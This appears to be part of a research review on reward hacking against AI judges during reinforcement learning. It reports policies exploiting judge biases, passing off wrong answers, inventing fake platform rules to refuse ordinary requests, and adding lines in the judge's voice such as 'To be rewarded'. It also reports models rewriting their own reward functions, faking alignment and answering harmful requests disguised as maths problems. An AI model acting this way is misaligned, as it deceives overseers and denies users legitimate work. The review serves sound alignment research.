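Take a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. If the judge accepts 21% of all answers, as on the hard problems, the pattern's average advantage is about +0.98. If it accepts 64%, as on the easy ones, the figure is −0.06, and training slightly discourages the pattern. On easy problems the policy does about as well by trying to solve them. (The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.)

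A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did little to protect it from exploitation. Two of the judges were a small DeepSeek reasoning model and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the crude patterns far more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

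Newer judges can also be vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted one of the crude patterns on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it.

### Adding a known bias

Stray symbols are a long way from the length and style biases that audits measure. Wang and colleagues tested features closer to those with CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers add a bias of their own choosing to the reward:

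reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 if the favoured feature is present

Qwen3.5-27B assigns the clean score, which runs from 0 to 1, and checks for the feature in a separate prompt. The software records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see when the total rises without any improvement in the clean score.

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. Each of the eight runs combined one dataset with one of four biases. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, the tone bias rewarded a warm or polite closing, the format bias rewarded a fixed structure, and the self-praise bias rewarded answers that praised themselves. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the runs.

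The onset of hacking is the step at which two things have both passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. Wang and colleagues compared it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among good answers / odds of the feature among poor answers

A good answer here is one with a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain the feature, the odds are 20:80 (0.25) for good answers and 10:90 (about 0.11) for poor ones, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor ones.

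| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited biases with a higher odds ratio sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good answers is reinforced along with them, whereas one found mostly in poor answers is held back by their low scores. This makes sense under GRPO, where an answer gains 0.5 for having the feature but can lose at least that much if its quality is lower.

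The pattern is based on three runs per dataset, and the study's additional runs weaken the evidence for it. The researchers repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. With both bonuses, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench, but its onset came more than 180 steps later. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relationship holds for every bonus size. The two settings use different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain the reversal.

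The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is. It equals 1 whether a feature appears in half of all good answers and half of all poor ones, or in one in a thousand of each, but the policy would receive the bonus 500 times as often in the first case. Exposure accounts for this, and it may explain why two runs showed no hacking, the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that polite closings are rare in instruction-following tasks and rigid structures are rare in medical answers, so that the policy seldom produced the features the bonus would have reinforced.

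Some features are also harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in 66% of attempts and each of the other three features in at least 95%. During training, the format bias spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while the lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

The self-praise bias did the most damage, although the policy took longest to exploit it. The policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench after training with that bias, 47.4 after training on the clean score alone, and 42.8 before training.

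A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is half the range of the clean score, probably more than most real biases add. With a bonus of 0.3, the policy still exploited the lexical bias on HealthBench, but it started at step 133 instead of step 91. CHERRL is therefore better evidence of which features a policy can learn to exploit, and in what order, than of how often training against an ordinary judge leads to hacking.

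### Plausible mistakes

A policy can also earn undeserved rewards with wrong answers whose errors the judge misses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and had to output an immediate verdict on whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on the probability the judge assigned to "yes".

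Wang measured how much more easily the policy fooled the judge than it had at the start:

fooled share = (false-positive rate now − false-positive rate at the start) / (1 − false-positive rate at the start)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled share is 0.5. The plateau is the average over steps 101 to 150. The judge's skill is the chance, before training, that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. These are the results for the smaller policy, which answered 33% of held-out problems correctly at the start:

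| Judge | Skill | Plateau | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 30% |
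| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Over all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill, so policies fooled the better judges less. This estimate is rough. Its confidence interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and is too narrow because the combinations share policies and judges. The larger judge in each family did better, but size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Skill doesn't explain all the differences either, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B were equally skilled but had plateaus of 0.67 and 0.82.

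No judge detectably improved accuracy on the held-out problems. When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that policy had not improved. The smaller policy showed no clear gain within 150 steps, even with the answer key.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary student work. In one, every step is right until the last, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. Among 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, the first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 and a slip in arithmetic in 54. Length does not explain why the judges accepted them. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and rejected ones averaged 146.

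This is mainly a lack of skill rather than a bias, since the judges failed to detect that the answers were wrong. Correcting for length or formatting would therefore do little to stop the policy from exploiting the judges. Some of the effect could still be a style bias if a fluent explanation made the judges less likely to check the sums. To find out, researchers would need to give a judge the same wrong solution in fluent and clumsy wording.

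Giving a judge the reference answer should help prevent mistakes of this kind, but it does not prevent all of them. Lyu and colleagues gave the reference answer to every judge they tested, and several still accepted answers that contained no number.

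## Whether learned exploits carry over to new questions and other judges

A policy that has learned to exploit a judge may still exploit that judge on questions outside its training set. Its answers may also fool a judge that had no part in its training.

An exploit can carry over to new questions without carrying over to other judges, or the reverse. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts "100 °C" as the boiling point of water on Everest. A policy that memorises this answer gains nothing on a question about Kilimanjaro, though other judges might accept the Everest answer too. A policy that learns to put a bold heading on every answer can do so on any question, but this raises its score only with judges that favour headings.

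### New questions, same judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied the first kind of transfer in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose mistakes the researchers chose.

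When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned that answer for that question alone. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so 9% of the effect carried over. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen to have nothing in common. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions but 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

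Yue and Vance put different grading mistakes on one scale:

transfer = effect on new questions / effect on training questions

| The grader's mistake | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers that have nothing in common | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers, beyond what other judges accept | 0.09 |
| Accepting wrong answers, including those that other judges accept | 0.26 |
| Rejecting right answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17 to 0.27 |
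| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

A policy can apply what it has learned to a new question only if the question or the policy's own answer contains some sign that the case is similar to earlier ones. The rise from 0.09 to 0.26 suggests that mistakes shared by several judges carry over better than mistakes specific to one judge. Answer form and question type explain half to two thirds of the shared mistakes.

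The clearest example of an exploit based on form comes from training against a grader that accepted 80% of wrong answers with five or more words. In all 8 runs, the trained model also gave long answers to new questions. An ordinary judge, OLMo-2 13B, had a similar effect on one dataset, where Llama's answers roughly doubled in length. About a third of the answers Llama had previously got wrong became right, so a change of form isn't always an exploit. In an extreme case, a smaller policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with one invented sentence that its judge accepted. Headings and a confident tone are also matters of form, so they should carry over better than wrong facts do, although these experiments did not include them.

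The finding that learned wrong answers don't carry over to new questions depends on how the policy is trained. Yue and Vance penalised the policy for drifting from the starting model. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no such penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%.

Wang also trained without a penalty. The rise in acceptance described in the previous section was on 200 problems outside the training set, so the ability to fool the judge clearly carried over to new questions. The answers were worked solutions, which leave more room than two-word answers for a persuasive style that works on any problem. The missing penalty or the longer answers could explain why the two studies differ, but neither study tests them separately.

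### When a judge doubts a whole category

At their default settings, most of the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. For the Llama policy, the Qwen3.5-9B judge then rejected any answer to which it gave less than a 98% chance of being right. It rejected the correct answer "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance.

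Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it could name before training. None of the 187 had appeared in training. It refused to name only 1% of the present-day capitals that it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers.

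Strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers graded with an answer key instead of the judge and rejected right answers at random, Llama policies that refused about as many questions overall refused 54% of the questions about former-state capitals. The other 44 percentage points come from which answers the judge rejected.

To show that the 12 verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed grader and then edited only its verdicts on those 12 answers:

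| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections refused 9% and 54%. A second test used three runs per setting and a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when the grader rejected them. In both cases Llama said "I don't know" to fewer than one in ten ordinary test questions, so the problem would not have been visible in its overall refusal rate.

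Training also led Llama to distinguish between former and present-day states more sharply than the judge did. When Llama named a capital correctly, the strict OLMo judge rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to name 89% of the capitals of former states and 5% of those of present-day ones.

This differs from the exploits in the previous section because the policy isn't presenting a bad answer as a good one. But the incentive is similar, since "I don't know" earns half a point more than a right answer that the judge rejects.

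The effect seems to occur only when the judge is fairly strict. At the default settings, Llama lost at most 1% of the former-state capitals under three of the four judges that Yue and Vance examined most closely, and 12% under the fourth. The researchers found a second lost category, questions asking which country a place is in, but both categories consist of short factual questions. In open-ended requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so the researchers had no category to test.

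### What a gap between two judges can show

To test the second kind of transfer, researchers score the policy's answers with the training judge and with a held-out judge, which played no part in the reward. The sum given near the start, in which a judge's score is quality plus bias plus noise, shows how to read the result. If both judges use the same scale and the noise averages out, subtracting one score from the other gives:

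training judge's score − held-out judge's score = training judge's bias − held-out judge's bias

A gain in quality raises both judges' scores equally, so the gap between the scores cannot by itself show whether the policy has improved. Suppose training raises quality by 2 points, adds 3 points through a bias that both judges share, and adds 4 through a bias that only the training judge has. The training judge's score rises by 9 points and the held-out judge's by 5. The gap of 4 correctly measures the exploit specific to the training judge, but a developer who trusts the held-out judge will believe that the policy improved by 5 points, when it improved by 2.

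If a model's scores rise much more with the training judge than with other judges, much of the gain was specific to the training judge. If the gains are similar, the model may have really improved, the judges may share a bias, or both.

The held-out judge may also have its own bias. If it penalises padding that the training judge rewards, a policy that learns to pad will score lower with the held-out judge even if its answers are no less accurate or complete.

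### Stronger judges as a check

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts. The two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

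The score from GPT-4o-mini rose on prompts outside the training set, so the exploit carried over to new questions. The score from Sonnet fell, so the exploit either did not work on that judge or worked too weakly to prevent the drop.

Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be more generous than the other. A fixed difference in generosity can't make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that responds to changes in the policy could, and the researchers accept that their two curves cannot rule this out. The answers suggest that Sonnet's scores were the more accurate ones. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and those to the science questions all reached the length limit.

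The paper is named for its remedy, which leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no single criterion is a reliable target. With half left out, Sonnet's average score over the last 200 of 600 steps was 2.0 points higher on the medical prompts and 7.0 points higher on the science ones. Scores still declined, but by less. On science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Each setting was run only once.

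*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-oss-120B. The held-out judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper distinguishes two ways the training score can mislead. In *verifier failure*, the training judge credits the policy for a criterion it has not met. With *rubric-design limitations*, the rubric leaves out something that matters, so the score can mislead even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

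To measure verifier failure, the study takes the criteria that the training judge has begun to credit since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three held-out judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were errors rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-oss-120B it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. The high starting rates include ordinary errors that the policy did not cause, and the rate can also rise because real improvements run out. The scores are better evidence of exploitation, because GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing while the held-out judges' scores levelled off, and on HealthBench the policy lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and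 450.

The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to give a temperature close to 70 °C and attribute it to low air pressure. A judge might accept an answer that does only one of these, treat the explanation as implied, or accept any mention of altitude. Each type made up roughly a third of the cases. The study concludes that the failures reflect fundamental limits of checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. That may be right, but both training judges came from OpenAI, and a third OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, wrote the descriptions used to sort the failures.

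A held-out judge that uses the same rubric cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong judge, the three held-out judges preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

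The rubrics encourage this, because 90% of their weight goes to things an answer should contain. Some of the preference for the original model could itself be a length bias, since judges from 2026 tend to penalise padding. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, which is a real loss of quality.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

In those studies, much of what the policy learned failed to convince stronger judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found more transfer on school mathematics problems, where the right answer is known. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, using direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. To keep accuracy low, Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning when it wrote the answers. On 1,319 test problems,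 the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Other judges then graded the same answers. The last column gives the fooled share, as defined in the previous section.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
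| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The exploit worked on every judge, but to very different degrees. It fooled Gemma almost as much as it fooled the training judge, but Llama much less, so whether a judge comes from another family doesn't predict its resistance well. By contrast, answers that researchers restyled to suit one judge, without any training, often failed to sway others. This is plausibly because headings help only with judges biased toward them, while any judge that doesn't check the calculation can miss a believable mistake. The accepted wrong answers were shorter after training than before and cleanly laid out, so length bias doesn't explain the result.

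In a second experiment, Zhou trained Gemma 3 12B five times as both policy and judge, and in three runs it learned to exploit its own judging. Qwen3-4B then graded answers from two of those runs and, as a control, from one run without the exploit. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% for the two runs with the exploit, but stayed at about 31% for the control. Training alone had therefore not made the answers more convincing to another judge.

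The damage is limited when the policy is usually right, because the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap was 9 points. With reasoning suppressed, the gap had reached 74 points.

### When the held-out judge is fooled as well

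*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows that a small gap can be badly misleading. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores, from 0 to 9, of the held-out judge, GPT-oss-120B, and then used them as judges to train three policies. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from GPT-oss-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores.

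Policies trained with judges that scored immediately ended up with nearly perfect training scores, but their scores from GPT-oss-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the drop. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, which would usually be taken as a sign that the policies had improved.

But when the researchers read the output of one of those policies, Llama 3.1-8B, they found that it had largely stopped answering. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful, the model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade the request. It then added a marker that made the response look finished, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The model used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. They rewrote GPT-oss-120B's instructions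 several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge reached 86.2%. That version invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

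How well a training judge agreed with GPT-oss-120B beforehand did not predict whether exploits would carry over. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a judge that gave scores without reasoning first reached 0.88, and the reasoning judge that trained the deceptive policy reached 0.86. Whether the judge learned from GPT-oss-120B's reasoning seems to have mattered more. Judges that learned to reason without copying it reached 0.85 and 0.86, but their policies fooled only the training judge. Copying the reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, which would make an exploit of one judge work on the other. The result may not extend to every judge or policy, because both held-out judges come from OpenAI and the policies based on Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2.

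### Juries as a reward

Three studies tried to prevent exploitation by rewarding the policy only for answers that several judges accepted, but the problem remained in all three. This defence should work if the judges make different mistakes, because an answer that fools one would fail with the others.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using four models' average confidence that a solution was correct as the reward. The four judges were Qwen3-4B itself and three models from three different developers. The reward was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

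An average across judges can rise even if only one is fooled, so Zhou instead required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all to accept the answer. Training under this rule raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%, without changing its accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not one of the three judges, accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after it. It had accepted 77% after training with a single judge, so training with three seems to have made the policy's mistakes more widely convincing. Qwen3-14B is not a fully independent check, however, because one of the three judges was also a Qwen model.

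The figures from Zhou's single-judge experiment help explain why juries fail. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the product of their false-positive rates means all three would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after it. They actually accepted 44% and 55%. Before training, the overlap in their mistakes nearly doubled the number of wrong answers that all three accepted. After training, each judge was so easy to fool that all three would have accepted almost half of the wrong answers even without that overlap.

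Yue and Vance found the same weakness in wrongly rejected answers. They used a majority vote of five judges, made strict enough to accept 35% of the untrained policy's answers. The vote told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge, but it still rejected 11 of the 12 right answers about former states for Qwen and 10 of 12 for Llama. After training, the policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The judges often rejected the same right answers. When one of four strict judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

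Having a judge write down its own answer first worked better than adding judges. Zhou had Qwen3-4B write its own solution before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt told it only to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. Zheng and colleagues had seen a similar improvement with GPT-4 in 2023. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so its mistakes under the other prompt came more from being shown a plausible answer than from a lack of skill.

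Zhou used this kind of judge for the reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented the exploit but left the policy's accuracy about the same. The method needs a final answer that software can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. It also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters became slightly easier to fool when it committed to a solution first.

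## The argument that shared biases teach a policy to track judges

A policy trained against biased judges might learn more than a list of their weaknesses. It might learn to work out what the present judge rewards and to supply that, whether or not it makes the answer better. Changing the judge would be a poor way to detect such a judge-tracking policy, because the policy would adapt to the new judge. The argument that training could produce one has five premises:

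1. Biases recur across judges and tasks.
2. The policy controls the features that the judges favour.
3. Training reinforces those features.
4. What the policy learns also works on other tasks and with other judges.
5. What it learns is a way of working out what the judge wants, not a fixed habit.

The first four claims could be true even if the fifth is false. For example, a policy that put a heading on every answer and always scored higher for it would satisfy the first four without tracking judges.

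### The first four premises

Biases recur in the weak sense that irrelevant features sway nearly every judge, but the same feature can help a response with one judge and hurt it with another, as padding does. The policy controls most of these features, but the main exception is position.

Much of the evidence that training reinforces the favoured features comes from planted features or small judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with an ordinary length bias. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and was rewarded more the less often the judge accepted the solution. In early runs the critiques grew much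 longer and the critic won on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's preference for long text. The model could solve nearly two thirds of the problems before training, so many of those wins were probably against correct solutions. The researchers had to penalise critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words.

Exploits often carry over to new questions, and sometimes to other judges. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to score well with a judge may generalise more easily than learning mathematics. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a policy trained with an answer key earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. For a policy trained with the judge, this gap widened only a little. They suggest that a judge makes much the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. That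 explanation fits exploits of form better than wrong facts. Yue and Vance found that wrong facts a policy had learned on one question mostly did not carry over to others.

### Habits, cues and models of the judge

Suppose a judge rewards bold headings. A policy with a fixed habit puts a heading on every answer, even one as short as "About 70 °C". A policy with a cue-triggered habit uses headings only when the prompt looks like an essay test. A policy with a model of the judge uses headings when it predicts that the judge will reward them. If it had evidence that the next judge penalised headings, it would drop them, even if training had never penalised a heading.

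All three policies can earn the same reward in training, so a developer cannot tell from the reward which one they have. When the judge changes, the fixed habit continues as before, while the cue-triggered habit changes only if the new judge comes with a familiar cue. A policy with a model of the judge can respond to any information about the new judge that it understands, and only this policy tracks judges in the full sense.

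Reinforcement learning can quickly teach a model to change its behavior in response to a cue. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B to answer harmful requests when they were rewritten as mathematics problems. A judge rewarded helpful answers to the rewritten requests, and the model lost points for answering the same requests in plain wording. After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of rewritten test requests, up from 8%. The share rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for plain requests, requests framed as story scenes, or requests beginning with "Hypothetically". The policy had learned to respond to one style and, to a lesser degree, a similar one, which did not require any knowledge of the judge.

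### Which judges make tracking pay

Whether tracking earns more than a habit depends on the pool of judges. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that length earns +0.40 under one judge and −0.12 under another, that brevity earns the opposite, and that each judge grades half of the answers. (Soumik measured these padding scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but a score from a pairwise test is not the same thing as a reward in training.)

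always writing long: (0.40 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.14

adapting to the judge: (0.40 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.26

Adapting gains 0.12 if the policy can identify the judge. When the identification is uncertain, a short answer scores better on average only if the probability of facing the judge that penalizes length is above 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12), or about 77%. A cue that raises this probability from 50% to 70% therefore doesn't change which length is best.

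| Pool of judges | Effect of length | Always writing long | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biased alike | +0.40 and +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Biased differently, with visible cues | +0.40 and −0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Biased differently, without cues | +0.40 and −0.40 | 0 | Not possible |

If all the judges share the same bias, a fixed habit earns a policy as much reward as tracking the judge would. Tracking earns more when the biases differ and the prompt reveals which judge is grading. Without such cues, the policy cannot adapt to the judge, and a fixed habit earns only the average of the biases. That average is zero if the biases cancel out, as in the table, but 0.14 if they are +0.40 and −0.12.

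So the first premise is in tension with the last. The more similar the judges' preferences are, the less a policy gains by working out which judge it faces. Tracking helps when irrelevant features sway every judge, but those features differ from judge to judge.

Most experiments on judge hacking used a single judge, which puts them in the top row of the table. Juries belong there too, because they combine several verdicts into one reward that follows the same rule on every question. Even a pool of judges with visible cues may not teach a policy to model them. With only two judges, the policy could learn one habit for each cue. Modeling the judge works better than learning separate habits only when there are many judges or when new ones keep appearing.

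### Remarks addressed to the judge

Kenton and colleagues also trained a policy without a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. As training continued, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policy began to add remarks in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of answers contained these remarks, and by 60% almost all did. In one published example, the policy answers a counting problem wrongly, then adds lines in which the opponent finds no flaw and the judge finds the logic easy to follow. It also writes "Easy win" and repeats "To be rewarded". The judge accepts the answer. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, although the judge had not changed.

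The policy's prompt said that its solution had to convince a judge, who might be less capable, and that an opponent named Bob would look for errors, although no opponent took part in these runs. So while the remarks look like the work of a policy that is thinking about its judge, the policy didn't have to come up with either character itself. If a remark appears in almost every answer, it is a fixed habit, even though it is about a judge. Some of the remarks read like private planning that ended up in the answer, so they may reflect actual reasoning about how the judge will react, but a policy that had merely found lines that raise the score would write them too. Researchers could test this by describing a different judge in the prompt, or none, and checking whether the remarks change.

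The reward also affects how often a policy summarizes or assesses its own answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses the 541 prompts of IFEval to compare policies trained with several rubric-based rewards. The untrained policy ended 10 answers with a summary or self-assessment and explicitly claimed once to have followed the instructions. After GRPO with a reward called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 answers this way and made 56 such claims. The policies trained with other rewards ended 15 to 23 answers this way and made at most two such claims.

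The additions lowered the Rubric-ARM policy's accuracy. The policy failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters, and its accuracy rose by 12 points under a looser check that also tests each answer without its first line, its last line or its bold type. The policy seems to have kept making additions that suited its training judge, because a policy that adapted to its grader would have left them out when the instructions ruled them out.

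The policy in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that refused requests by inventing rules is a mixed case. It used its template out of habit, but it needed some understanding of each request to invent a rule that fit. It did not need to understand the judge to do this.

A training process can also track a judge without the policy doing so. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser revised a model's prompt to raise the scores a judge gave the model. The optimiser detected that the judge gave great weight to certain keywords, and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of them. The model only followed this fixed instruction. Reinforcement learning may often work the same way, with the algorithm finding what the judge rewards by trial and error and the policy learning the behaviour without forming a model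 of the judge.

### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

If a policy that learns to game one kind of grader also starts to game a very different kind, it has probably learned something more general than a stylistic habit. The best-known early evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated the behavior. The review cautions that such a curriculum is artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

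*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied conditions closer to ordinary training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a model that learned to cheat in coding environments also became misaligned more broadly. In some tests it pretended to be aligned or behaved in ways that resembled sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. Sabotage is not an obvious way to please a grader, so the breadth of the change is a reason to doubt that the model had simply learned to track graders.

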